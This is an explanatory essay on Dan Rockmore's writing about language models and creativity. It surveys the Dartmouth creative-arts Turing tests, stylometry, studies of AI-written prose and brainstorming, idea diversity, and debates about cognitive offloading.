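# Dan Rockmore's essays on language models, writing and creativity

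## Who Dan Rockmore is, and his view of machine creativity before ChatGPT

Dan Rockmore is a professor of mathematics and computer science at Dartmouth College. He also directs its Neukom Institute for Computational Science, which supports computational work in the arts, sciences, engineering, medicine and business. He earned his doctorate in mathematics at Harvard in 1989, according to Dartmouth's *Daniel Rockmore*, and has worked at Dartmouth since 1991. His early research dealt with algorithms for hard mathematical problems. His interest later moved to the overlap of artificial intelligence and human creativity, according to Dartmouth NEXT's *Professor Daniel Rockmore on Machine Learning and Creativity*, and he has used computers to look for patterns and style in texts from many periods. He also co-edited *Law as Data*, a book on the computational analysis of legal texts.

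Alongside the research he writes for general readers and makes documentaries, including *The Math Life* and a film about BASIC, the programming language that two Dartmouth professors released in 1964 so that students outside the sciences could use computers. Salon's *Daniel Rockmore* lists The New Yorker, Slate and The Atlantic among the places that have published him. His essays on what machines do to creative and scholarly work are few:

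- July 2017, Slate: "Humans and Machines Can Make Beautiful Music Together"
- 7 November 2019, The New Yorker: "The Myth and Magic of Generating New Ideas"
- 7 January 2020, The New Yorker: "What Happens When Machines Learn to Write Poetry"
- January 2024, The New Yorker: "How Much of the World Is It Possible to Model?"
- 2025, The New Yorker: an essay on brainstorming with a chatbot
- July 2026, The New York Times: an essay on AI

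The exact 2019 and 2020 dates come from two entries on the arts news site ArtsJournal, *The Mysterious Alchemy Of How We Generate New Ideas* (2019) and *What Poetry Can Learn From Machine Learning* (2020). The Neukom Institute linked to the essay on models on 16 January 2024.

Between the poetry essay and the essay on models, in November 2022, the company OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a chatbot, meaning a large language model that people use through conversation. A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given "The cat sat on the", the model assigns a probability to every token it knows: perhaps 0.2 to "mat", 0.05 to "floor" and almost nothing to "whilst". Jeong and Rockova (2025), in *From Small to Large Language Models*, a review for statisticians, give the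 rule that connects these small predictions to whole passages. The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it assigns a high probability to real text. To write, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again on the longer text. Developers train chatbots further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings. The model learns what it can about plot and rhyme from patterns in its training text, since the basic procedure contains no rules for either.

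### Poetry as the next test

Rockmore wrote about machine poetry when the programs that wrote it were still a specialist interest. Dartmouth's *What Happens When Machines Learn to Write Poetry* (2020) reprinted a passage in which he calls the history of intelligent machines "one of moving goalposts". He says that once a machine can do one thing, people ask whether it can do another, and they tend to pick something emotional that seems especially human. In his example, a robot that cleans crumbs from the living room impresses and frightens people less than one that could leave them with a lump in the throat.

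Rockmore had noticed the habit some years earlier. The classic benchmark was the Turing test, which a machine passes when judges cannot tell its output from a person's. In connection with a 2016 contest, he told the Santa Fe Institute that even with a test like that, people "always say a computer can't write a ...".

Poetry suited him as the next goal because it draws on inspiration and comedy, while many of its forms come close to computation. A program can check that a sonnet has fourteen lines and a fixed rhyme scheme, but such checks can't show whether the poem moves anyone. Elsewhere in the essay, in lines that ArtsJournal quoted, he writes that code is also an art of words and punctuation, with indentations and stanzas on the page, and that a close reader of good code can feel awe at how it captures an idea. The MIT Press Reader's *Can AI Write Authentic Poetry?* also treats poetry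 as an early indicator, but ranks it as surely the least significant of AI's consequences.

Rockmore then ties poetry to the founding document of artificial intelligence, a 1955 proposal by four researchers for a summer workshop at Dartmouth, which gave the field its name. The researchers planned to try "to find how to make machines use language, form abstractions and concepts", and they hoped for machines that would improve themselves. Rockmore concedes that they never mentioned poetry outright, but he finds its spirit, "if you squint", in their plans to study the rules that connect thought with the manipulation of words, and in their interest in how creativity relates to randomness.

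The link is loose, as he acknowledges, and it fits a little awkwardly with the idea of moving goalposts. If language and creativity were part of the plan in 1955, then asking a machine for a poem doesn't move the goalposts, because the demand is as old as the field. People have changed which achievements they accept as evidence along the way. The goalpost idea also leaves open whether they are being unfair. They may be refusing to give credit, or they may have learned from each success that the task needed less intelligence than they had assumed. Dartmouth, where the workshop was held, was still taking up the question seventy years later, with a conference titled "What Must Remain Human?" scheduled for October 2026.

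### The contests in Dartmouth's arts Turing tests

Rockmore had tried to run the test before he wrote the essay. In May 2016 he and Michael Casey, another Dartmouth professor, held the Neukom Institute's "Turing Tests in the Creative Arts", with contests for sonnets, short stories and dance music. The organisers set a modest standard in their announcement, which the World Economic Forum (2016) published. They wanted work that people could not distinguish from a human's, "though perhaps not yet so advanced as Shakespeare, O. Henry or Daft Punk".

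Dartmouth's *Competition Results!* (2016) describes the contests and gives the scores. In the sonnet contest, each of three judges received ten poems, six by people and four by the two competing programs. All three judges correctly identified every poem as human or machine-written. In the story contest, the judges read eight human stories and three machine ones. No program won, though one story fooled one judge. The runner-up program shuffled sentences its author had written in advance. In the dance music contest, three human DJs and three programs each played for ten minutes from behind a screen while more than a hundred people danced and voted by text message. To pass, a program needed 50% of the votes to be for "human". The best two reached 39% and 38%, although one program had passed in an earlier online poll.

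Only two programs entered the sonnet contest, so the perfect scores show what two teams could do in 2016 but are weak evidence of what was possible. The dance results don't include a matching figure for the human DJs. If the crowd also doubted that some of them were human, 39% was closer to a pass than it looks. In Dartmouth's *Can Robot Artists Create Human-Quality Work?* (2016), Rockmore said the algorithms seemed "not yet able to imitate human kinds of poetry", though he called the code amazing. *Dartmouth contest shows computers aren't such good poets* (2016) reports that Casey answered "Maybe" when asked whether an algorithm could replicate the nuance of a story.

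The following year one entry did pass. Music Plus One is a program that accompanies a human player, who takes the lead. In the Neukom Institute's *Awards Announced for 2017 Turing Tests in Creative Arts* (2017), Rockmore said the results led away from the debate about humans versus machines and toward the "more optimistic" question of how the two can work together. The title of his Slate essay, a month later, has the same theme. He told Digital Trends that the organisers were not really thinking about practical uses. He was interested in the "fuzzy fractal boundary" between two different kinds of intelligence, and what it might reveal about the creative process.

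A Turing test is poorly suited to that last purpose. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of its judges that it was a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, whose limited English excused its mistakes. Critics replied that the test rewards deception. A persona can't excuse a sonnet's flaws in quite this way, but the judge still sees only the finished poem and learns nothing about how it was written.

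Rockmore's 2019 essay is about that hidden part, where mathematical ideas come from. The paragraphs that Dartmouth reprinted in *The Myth and Magic of Generating New Ideas* (2019) open with a childhood walk in Metuchen, New Jersey. He was puzzling over how to divide a pie fairly. Halving gave two, four or eight pieces, but he got stuck on three, five and six. His father, a mathematical physicist of few words, let him think, and by the end of the walk Rockmore had found that twelve can be divided by one, two, three, four and six. He took this for a remarkable discovery and wanted the world to think in twelves. In a later passage that ArtsJournal quoted, he writes that the step from taking tests to posing and then proving theorems is hard to put into words, and that his own ideas have always felt "contingent and magical" to him.

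The computer scientist Cal Newport retells another episode from the essay. As a young professor, Rockmore was looking with colleagues for a faster way to solve a large class of wave equations. In Newport's account, they spent their days at the blackboard "chasing one wrong idea after another", and the insight came to Rockmore as he crested the last hill on a run. One person's memories can't establish a theory of creativity, but these emphasize finding the question and a long stretch of failed attempts, and none of Dartmouth's contests tested a program for either.

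### Style as something to count

Rockmore's academic work on writing includes stylometry, the measurement of style by counting, for example, how often an author uses common words. The method's best-known success was determining who wrote twelve of the *Federalist Papers*, essays of 1787–88 in support of the United States Constitution, that both Alexander Hamilton and James Madison had a claim to. Sentence length didn't distinguish the two men, since Hamilton averaged 34.55 words and Madison 34.59, as Time magazine reported when the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace presented their solution. Small words were more useful, because Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every 1,000 words, 18 times as often as Madison.

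Suppose a disputed essay has 2,000 words. At Hamilton's rate it should contain "upon" about six times, and at Madison's rate about a third of a time, so usually not at all. If the word turns up independently at a steady rate, the standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives these chances:

| Uses of "upon" | Chance if Hamilton wrote it | Chance if Madison wrote it | The count favours |
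|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 72% | Madison, about 290 to 1 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 24% | Madison, about 16 to 1 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 4.0% | neither |
| 3 | 8.9% | 0.4% | Hamilton, about 20 to 1 |

Real writers use words in clusters, so the true odds are less extreme, and a single word can mislead. Mosteller and Wallace combined 30 words and attributed eleven of the papers to Madison outright, with odds of 80 to 1 that he also wrote the twelfth. Time magazine reasonably objected that Hamilton might have written the papers and Madison might have struck out every "upon" while editing. Word counts show who settled the final wording, and that person may not have come up with the ideas.

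In 2012 Rockmore and three co-authors applied the same kind of counting to literary history. *Quantitative Patterns of Stylistic Influence in the Evolution of Literature* (Hughes, Foti and colleagues, 2012) compared 7,733 books by 537 authors from Project Gutenberg, a free library of out-of-copyright texts. According to Discover, the study included only authors who wrote after 1550 and had at least five digitised books in English. The team counted only 307 "content-free" words, such as prepositions and articles (Gizmodo, *Statistics proves once and for all that authors are a product*). Authors resembled others of their own time in style, and the influence of earlier writers faded faster the more modern the author. Style changed little between 1550 and 1783, but by the twentieth century authors were closer to their contemporaries than to their predecessors, according to *Research quantifies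 literary trends* (2012) in the student newspaper The Dartmouth.

Rockmore's explanation, reported by Dartmouth (2012), depends on whether reading shapes style. He said there is now so much to read that people are less likely to spend most of their reading on the older classics. But the study measured resemblance and had no record of what anyone read. Barbara Will, an English professor at Dartmouth, questioned whether content-free words are enough to determine an author's style. Her colleague Aden Evens feared that numerical certainty would displace the critique of ambiguity, which he regards as the distinctive skill of the humanities. James Hughes, the study's lead author, called such criticism "incredibly pertinent" and claimed only that traditional reading can benefit from quantitative evidence.

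By 2025 Rockmore's group had replaced the word counts with language models. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), including Rockmore, trained a small model from scratch for each of eight authors, among them Jane Austen, Charles Dickens and Mark Twain. They trained each model on about 643,000 tokens from that author's books only, and held one book out. They then measured how well every model predicted every held-out book, using the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. They stopped training at a loss of 3.0, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in twenty.

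The team repeated the procedure ten times with different held-back books and samples. Each time, the author's own model had the lowest loss on the author's book, so every book was matched correctly. They also tried the fifteenth Oz book, which was first published under L. Frank Baum's name but which scholars now attribute to Ruth Plumly Thompson. Thompson's model predicted it better than Baum's did. Style in this sense lies in the combination of function words, content words and parts of speech. When the team blanked out the content words and kept the function words, the models picked up reliable patterns for only five of the eight authors. They did so for six authors with content words alone, and for three with parts of speech alone.

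Eight well-known authors are an easy test, and the method always picks the closest match among the candidates, even when the true author isn't one of them. Bigger models are also not always better at identifying authors. On the *Federalist Papers*, Jeong and Rockova found that ready-made numerical summaries of text from general language models separated Hamilton from Madison less cleanly than a small statistical model built on function words. Stropkay and colleagues avoided that problem by training each model on a single author. Their method also assumes that a program that predicts an author's next word well has learned something about how that author writes, and can use the same predictions to produce more writing like it.

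### When readers prefer the machine

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) examines how good machine writing can be. The researchers recruited 28 writers from leading American master of fine arts (MFA) programmes in creative writing. These writers and the models behind three chatbots wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 prize-winning authors, including Han Kang and Margaret Atwood. Writers and models worked from the same brief, which included 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the passage should contain. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared passages in pairs without knowing which came from a machine.

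In the odds ratios below, a figure above 1 means that readers leaned toward the machine.

| | MFA-trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted model, closeness to the author's style | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Prompted model, quality of writing | 0.13 | 1.82 |
| Fine-tuned model, closeness to the author's style | 8.16 | 16.65 |
| Fine-tuned model, quality of writing | 1.87 | 5.42 |

The ratios make the readers' preferences look stronger than they were. The study estimates that MFA-trained readers chose the fine-tuned passages in about 58% of quality comparisons, and general readers in 70%. The general readers also agreed with one another on quality barely more than chance. Still, the reversal among trained readers is large, and fine-tuning seems to have caused it by removing habits such as clichés. A leading AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned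 ones. The models, GPT-4o and its 2024 rivals, are now several generations old, so the poor results for prompting are no guide to current systems. Chakrabarty and colleagues also cite a later blind quiz in The New York Times, in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI passages.

In 2016 the judges at Dartmouth spotted every machine sonnet, and within a decade trained readers in a study by Chakrabarty and colleagues were choosing machine prose over that of their peers. This fits Rockmore's view that people replace a goal once machines reach it, though the contests and the study measured different things. Dartmouth's judges had to say which poems came from a machine, while the study's readers had to say which passage was better, and a reader can prefer a text while suspecting that a machine wrote it. The study's evidence that the passages are hard to detect comes from software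 rather than from human readers.

Neither result shows that the machine is creative. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports that Nils Köbis and Luca Mossink, who ran an earlier experiment with machine poetry, made the same reservation about their own findings. In the 2025 study, the events and characters came from the brief, and the voice came from the author's life's work. Chakrabarty and colleagues answer that choosing words, syntax and narrative framing is itself creative composition, and they checked that the passages did not copy the originals. They have a point, because the human writers worked from the same brief, so anyone who denies that the machine was creative on this task should be ready to say the same of the writers. But since the design left both sides little to invent, the study cannot show which would be better at finding something worth working on, as Rockmore described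 in 2019.

The comparisons were also blind, and Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether readers would keep their preference if they knew the source. Rockmore had given his personal answer in August 2021, when he spoke to Dartmouth NEXT in an interview for a Dartmouth lecture series. He called whether a machine can write a novel "an enduring and fascinating question". If one could, he said, he would be interested in the next thing a machine can do. He too would move the goalposts, but without alarm. He added, "But it wouldn't stop me from going home and reading books."

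## The chatbot as a partner in thinking

Rockmore's August 2025 New Yorker essay "What It's Like to Brainstorm with a Bot" returns to the question of where ideas come from, this time with a chatbot involved. He begins by saying that good academics are always working, because they are stuck most of the time and can't leave a problem behind until they solve it or another one takes its place.

### An hour on the road to Hanover

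Rockmore's example is Luke Chang, a Dartmouth neuroscientist who studies what happens in people's heads when they communicate. Chang was driving back to Hanover, the college's home town, and thinking about his computer model of facial expression. The model was decent, but he wanted it to be convincing. It had to encode the many ways a face conveys a state of mind, and then draw them. He had been trying to build in measurements of "action units", standard codes for small facial movements such as raising the corners of the mouth, but his software kept producing cartoonish sketches instead of lifelike faces.

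Years earlier, Rockmore writes, Chang might have puzzled over this alone for the whole drive. Instead, he talked to ChatGPT for an hour. He explained how the model worked and where it went wrong, asked questions and tried out guesses. ChatGPT made suggestions and asked questions of its own, only some of which led anywhere. Eventually it suggested looking into "disentanglement", which Rockmore describes as a way of simplifying mathematical models that have grown unwieldy. Chang was interested. He asked ChatGPT to explain the concept, then how to implement it, and finally asked, "Can you just write some code?"

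A simple example shows why the suggestion suited his problem. Suppose a face has only two properties, identity (*i*) and amount of smile (*s*). A tangled program might store their sum and difference, *a* = *i* + *s* and *b* = *i* − *s*. A face with identity 3 and smile 1 then has *a* = 4 and *b* = 2. Raising *a* to 5 to broaden the smile gives *i* = (5 + 2)/2 = 3.5 and *s* = (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5. The smile is broader, but the face has also started to turn into someone else's. A disentangled program stores *i* and *s* separately, so a user can change the smile without changing the person.

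Real models use far more numbers and have to learn the separation from example faces. Accuracy alone won't produce it, because *a* and *b* describe every face just as accurately as *i* and *s* do. Somebody has to know that identity and expression are worth separating and build that knowledge in through labelled examples or some other constraint.

### What the drive supports

The essay's subheading puts its thesis in a line: A.I. "doesn't just take prompts—it gives them, too". Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

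1. Good ideas often come out of conversation.
2. A chatbot is a tireless and widely read partner for conversation.
3. It makes suggestions as well as taking orders.
4. So talking to one can extend a scholar's creativity.

Rockmore's own history gives mixed support to the claim about conversation. In the wave-equation episode from his 2019 essay, he and his colleagues talked at a blackboard for days, but the insight came while he was out running, so talk may prepare an idea without producing it. Chang's drive also has no comparison case. He might have thought of disentanglement by himself, or a machine-learning colleague in the passenger seat might have named it in ten minutes. But he had no such colleague with him, and most researchers usually don't either.

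Rockmore calls ChatGPT upbeat, inexhaustible and unfazed by failure. Its training probably mattered more than its stamina. A search engine is most useful to someone who already knows the word "disentanglement", and Chang had only a description of what was going wrong. A model trained on a great deal of technical writing can find the word from the description. The good cheer seems less valuable, since encouragement that never varies doesn't help a researcher choose between ideas.

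Chang's case best supports the claim that chatbots make suggestions. He hadn't asked about disentanglement, and hearing of it changed what he did next. Yet he had chosen the problem and built the model they were discussing, and he could tell which ideas were worth pursuing. Rockmore's description of "human and machine feeling their way through the fog together" makes the two sound more alike than they were. A beginner who heard the same suggestions would have had much more trouble sorting them.

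One conversation during a drive is enough to show that a chatbot can give an expert a useful lead. Finding out how often this happens, or whether the technique would fix the faces, would take other evidence.

### Who gets the credit

The words "tool", "partner" and "author" describe different roles a chatbot might have in the work. A tool carries out a task its user sets. A partner contributes something the other person didn't ask for, which changes the direction of the work. An author decides what goes into the finished work and answers for it if it is wrong.

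By these definitions, ChatGPT was a partner when it brought up disentanglement and a tool when Chang asked it for code. Chang would be the author of any paper that followed. It would be good for him to mention the chatbot, as he would thank a colleague for a tip, but he would need to cite the researchers who developed disentanglement, since ChatGPT only introduced him to their idea.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang is much stricter about credit. In The New Yorker's *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*, he argues that art consists of many choices and that writing a short prompt involves very few, so the person who typed it can't take credit for how exquisite the resulting image may be. AI art is often compared with photography, and Chiang suspects that early photography didn't look like an art because people couldn't see many choices in setting up a camera and starting the exposure. His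 argument depends on the number of choices, not the equipment, so it leaves room for an artist who spends months steering an image generator.

Most of this doesn't apply to brainstorming. Chang wasn't making art, and a method for drawing faces is as good as the faces it draws, whoever thought of it. He also spent an hour choosing what to explain, pursue and drop, rather than typing one line and accepting the result. Chiang's objection does apply to the request for code, because that request is a short prompt and the resulting program would depend on many choices that Chang never mentioned, such as how heavily to penalise a mix-up between identity and expression. If he used the code without reading it, those choices wouldn't be his.

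A chatbot also influences choices earlier, by supplying the options. A single researcher with an unusual problem may benefit from this with no downside, but when thousands of people ask for ideas, it matters whether they all get the same ones.

### Better ideas that resemble one another

Byung Cheol Lee and Jaeyeon Chung ran six randomised experiments in which people did creative tasks with ChatGPT, with web search or with no help. Raters scored the answers made with ChatGPT between 0.32 and 1.88 standard deviations higher for creativity. If scores follow a bell curve, a random answer made with ChatGPT would be rated more creative than a random one made without it about 59% of the time at the low end of that range and 91% at the high end. In *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT on Creativity"* (2025), Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues reran the analysis on the original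 data and got the same main results.

Lennart Meincke, Gideon Nave and Christian Terwiesch of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School went back to these experiments and measured how much the answers differed. According to the Mack Institute's *New in Nature*, ideas from ChatGPT users were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons across five experiments. One task was to invent a toy from a brick and a fan. Nine people who used ChatGPT independently called theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* reports that only 6% of the ChatGPT group's ideas were unique, compared with 100% in the group without it. GPT-4's ideas were more varied than those of the older GPT-3.5 but much less varied than people's, according to Axios' *Study* (2025).

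Meincke's explanation follows from how language models produce text. Separate conversations draw on the same probabilities, so if a model gives one idea a probability of 0.2, about 20 of every 100 people who type the same request will get it. People thinking for themselves draw on different experiences. Many users also added to the problem by typing similar prompts. Knowledge at Wharton reports the researchers' advice to vary the prompts, try several models and start from human ideas.

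Measures like the one Meincke's team used can exaggerate the gap because they depend on wording as well as meaning. In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) report that two people's nearly identical suggestions about eating fruit scored 0.37 for similarity, while a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, both from a language model, scored 0.71. They therefore classified ideas by content. They had 99 people and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o propose ten fitness products each, then sorted every product by the kind of fitness it served, the psychological need it met and its physical form. Of the 810 possible combinations, the people covered 208 and the model covered 89.

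Within a session, however, GPT-4o was no more repetitive than a person. For both, each new idea added about one new category out of a possible three. The sessions began too much alike. When Deng and colleagues told each session to answer as a different ordinary person, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, the model also reached 208 combinations. With well-known fitness entrepreneurs as the characters, it reached 164. The researchers then also told the model to draft short titles, make them bolder and more distinct, and only afterwards write them out. With both instructions, the model covered 240 combinations, against 196 for an equal number of people. A similar drafting procedure didn't help the human participants, who covered 184.

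Progress in the models hasn't fixed the sameness, though these results make it look like a fault of lazy prompting. In groups of ten sessions, the first ideas from the newer GPT-5.6 Sol covered about four categories on average, compared with nearly nine for GPT-4o and about fourteen for people. This probably affected Chang less than someone who asks for a toy, because he brought an unusual problem and an hour's worth of detail. These may move a conversation away from the common starting point much as a character does, though Deng and colleagues didn't test that.

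### What happens when someone carries the ideas out

In the car, Chang thought disentanglement sounded really interesting. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) examined how far such first impressions can be trusted. In an earlier study, experts had rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than those of human researchers. All the ideas concerned new ways of prompting language models. For the follow-up, the team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Of these ideas, 24 came from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 19 came from people. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and wrote short papers about them. Another 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from.

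| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The AI ideas lost about two points overall and the human ideas about 0.6. The human ideas finished ahead on every measure, but 43 ideas, each with one average score, are too few to rule out chance as the explanation for that lead. The AI ideas' larger drop is statistically significant. Part of the reason is that the first reviewers tended to assume that a method would work, while the later ones could see whether it had. Some AI proposals also called for large human evaluations, such as having native speakers of different languages rate the output. To save time and money, the researchers replaced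 human judges with automatic scoring in six AI projects. Si and colleagues found the same pattern without those six.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, so the sizes of these drops may be different for newer ones. The lesson for brainstorming, that a suggestion can impress an expert because it sounds like good research, is less likely to become outdated.

A partner that is wrong most of the time can still be worth having if its ideas take little effort to get. In *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs*, Gu and Krenn (2026) had 110 research group leaders at Germany's Max Planck Society rate 4,451 ideas from 1 to 5. GPT-4 had tailored the ideas to the leaders' recent papers. The average rating was 2.4 and the most common was 1, but a quarter of the ideas got a 4 or a 5. If every idea had the same independent 25% chance of being that interesting, ten suggestions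 would include at least one interesting idea about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Some leaders are surely harder to please than others, so the real figure is lower, and someone would still have to read all ten suggestions.

Gu and Krenn also ran a small blind comparison with six of the leaders. Ideas by doctoral students averaged 2.47, GPT-4's 2.50 and GPT-5.2's 2.58, with no clear difference between them. The students had only ten minutes per idea and no internet, which made them easier to match. In the main survey, the leaders were less interested in an idea the further the proposed collaborator's field lay from their own, which complicates the praise for a widely read partner. Gu and Krenn point out that the leaders may simply prefer what they know. But a chatbot's breadth helps only someone willing to explore another field, as Chang was.

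### A genre under attack

Published responses to Rockmore's essay seem to be scarce. A month after it appeared, the editors of the New York literary magazine n+1 attacked related essays in *Large Language Muddle* (2025). They call the genre the "AI-and-I essay" and count more than a dozen examples in The New Yorker between April and July 2025. The full text, also available as Truthdig's *Large Language Muddle*, names Meghan O'Rourke, D. Graham Burnett, Joshua Rothman, Kyle Chayka, Hua Hsu and Paul Bloom. It isn't a reply to Rockmore, since it doesn't name him and his essay came out after the period it covers.

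The editors say the typical essay begins with dismay about students and reading. The writer then tries a chatbot, is impressed, and falls back on the idea that people are special because they fail and doubt. The editors regard this as surrender. They want writers and teachers to refuse AI in intellectual work and to make its use shameful, because they object to who owns it, what it consumes and whose writing it was built from.

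Rockmore's opening doesn't fit the pattern well, because it begins with a scientist's technical problem, with no dismay to overcome, and describes a chatbot as putting up with failure cheerfully. The objections about ownership and waste still apply to Chang's hour with ChatGPT as much as to anyone's, even though he got a good lead out of it. The editors' claims about what the technology can do are easier to test. In Truthdig's reprint, they write that AI "can only recognize and repeat embedded word chains" and predict that its improvement, which they say is already slowing, will stall. Chang's case suggests that even recombination can be useful, since he needed a technique from the existing literature.

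### A proof made with AI

A mathematical result from 2026 counts against both claims. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how regularly the prime numbers are spread. In *The human voice*, the novelist Robin Sloan (2026) calls the short note in which Alpöge presented the proof "so clearly and beautifully human" despite the AI assistance. He contrasts it with the AI companies' own publications, which he finds increasingly smooth and very rarely signed, and he asks who wrote them.

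Alpöge's signature makes him the author in the sense defined above, since readers know whom to ask if the proof contains a mistake. But the signature doesn't show whether the AI was his tool or his partner. That depends on what the AI contributed that he hadn't asked for.

A proof checker can do much of the work of judging a formal proof by going through it line by line, but a person has to look at Chang's faces and decide whether they are convincing. Rockmore's picture of a chatbot that suggests while an expert judges therefore fits Chang's problem better than it fits a formal proof. Proving the Riemann hypothesis also doesn't test whether a model can find a question worth asking, which mattered so much to Rockmore in 2019, because a person posed the hypothesis long ago.

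## Limits and costs: models, mental skills, teaching and the state

Rockmore's New Yorker essay "How Much of the World Is It Possible to Model?" came out on 15 January 2024, according to Dartmouth Engineering (2024). It is about mathematical models, which are simplified descriptions of part of the world, in equations or code, that people use to explain or predict it. One of his examples is a model by two Dartmouth professors, David Roberts and Keith Paulsen. In a passage that Dartmouth quoted, Rockmore writes that surgeons now routinely plan brain operations with models derived from it, and that modelling in general "is now routine".

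### What perfect circles left out

Rockmore writes that a successful model has to "replicate the known while generalizing into the unknown". He illustrates this with astronomy in a paragraph reprinted by Dartmouth (2024). For centuries, astronomers described the Sun, Moon and planets as moving around the Earth on perfect circles, a preference he attributes partly to religious dogma. These models worked to some degree but never perfectly. More data and "more expansive thinking" led to a better model, in which the planets follow ellipses around the Sun.

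A model of Mars's orbit can have nearly the right shape and still put the planet in the wrong place. The orbit is almost a circle, only about 0.4% narrower than it is long. But the Sun is off-centre by 9.3% of half the orbit's length, and Mars moves about 21% faster at its closest point to the Sun than at its farthest. If a model moves Mars at a steady speed around a circle centred on the Sun, the planet's predicted position, seen from the Sun, is sometimes off by 10.7 degrees, or about 21 times the width of the full Moon in our sky.

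Ancient astronomers knew about the planet's uneven speed and corrected for it with off-centre circles and with small circles carried around on larger ones. With enough circles, such a model can trace almost any repeating path, so an astronomer can make it match the record without learning why the planet speeds up. The model left out the Sun's pull, and adding more circles wouldn't have included it.

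Rockmore's short version merges two changes. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre in 1543 but kept circular motion. Johannes Kepler replaced the circles with an ellipse for Mars in 1609, after a careful circular model missed the observations by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. His ellipses later helped Isaac Newton find the law of gravitation, which supports Rockmore's remark that "better models help us learn". Ellipses don't fully describe the orbits either. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and the pull of the other planets explains all but 43 arcseconds of the turning per century. The remainder went unexplained until Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1915.

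Both discoveries came from small errors in models that worked very well, and Rockmore advises people to look for such errors. In Dartmouth's *On the limits of mathematical models*, he writes that people should be "always asking why the math is so effective, recognizing where it isn't", and should investigate the cases in between.

Few readers seem to have published responses to the essay. In a short post under the same title, the blogger eleith agrees that a good model is worth a lot to people who accept its limits, and calls the connection with overconfidence and the use of language models enlightening. According to a summary in the post, the essay also covers how complex and opaque the models behind AI have become and the risk of mistaking correlation for causation.

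Rockmore's advice is much harder to apply to a language model than to an orbit. An astronomer can say what each number in Kepler's ellipse means, while a large language model contains billions of numbers that its developers can't interpret one by one. The AI-assisted proofs of 2026 are good evidence that such models can go beyond what people already knew, but they don't show why the models succeed or where they will fail.

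### The argument from writing, print and calculators

People who rely on a tool may also lose the ability to manage without it. In the September–October issue of the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine (2026), Rockmore responded to the fear that AI will cause "human enfeeblement", the loss of mental skills through reliance on machines. What he told the magazine's writer, Judith Hertog, amounts to this argument:

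1. Writing, print and calculators each changed how people think.
2. Socrates was right that writing would weaken people's capacity to memorise.
3. People who no longer had to memorise so much could use their minds for other things.
4. So if AI changes how people think, the change isn't necessarily bad.

Rockmore credits the point about freed capacity to cognitive scientists. They use the term "cognitive offloading" for handing a mental task, such as remembering or calculating, to a tool.

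If writing weakened memory and still left people better off, then losing a skill to a tool doesn't have to be a disaster. History supports this modest conclusion, but three tools that turned out well can't show that the next one will. To show that, the argument must also assume that a chatbot resembles writing, print and calculators in the ways that made them worth having, a premise Rockmore leaves unstated. Schneider (2025), in *What if I Were an AI professor?*, starts from a similar list, with early computers in place of calculators, and asks when offloading helps and when it crowds out essential skills.

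In a school problem, a coat costs £80, and a shop takes off 25% and then adds 20% tax. A pupil with a calculator still has to work out that the price is 80 × 0.75 × 1.2 to get the answer, £72, but a pupil with a chatbot can paste in the question. The calculator frees the pupil to think about the problem. The chatbot can do that thinking too, and it's less clear what the pupil will do with the freedom it gives.

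In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates fears that readers will seem wise without being so, and he objects that a written text can't answer questions. A chatbot can answer questions, so it improves on the book in that respect. But the first fear has become more serious, because a student can now submit a competent essay on a subject without having read about it.

### A forklift in the weight room

In a talk at Princeton in March 2025, Ted Chiang asked students to think of themselves as athletes in training and of their future jobs as the sport. He said that neither they nor their professors know which sport it will be, but that strength training will help with any of them, and writing essays is strength training for the brain. He compared using ChatGPT to write them to "bringing a forklift into the weight room".

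Chiang explained the comparison in Princeton's Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025). Nobody expects an exercise programme to work without exertion, and he thinks mental exercise also takes effort, though its gains come more slowly. Assignments help students learn to think only if the students do the work themselves. Chiang also disputes the history Rockmore relies on, at least for creative writing. He says a writer can do pretty much the same work with a pencil, a typewriter or a word processor, because none of them gives more control over sentences than the others.

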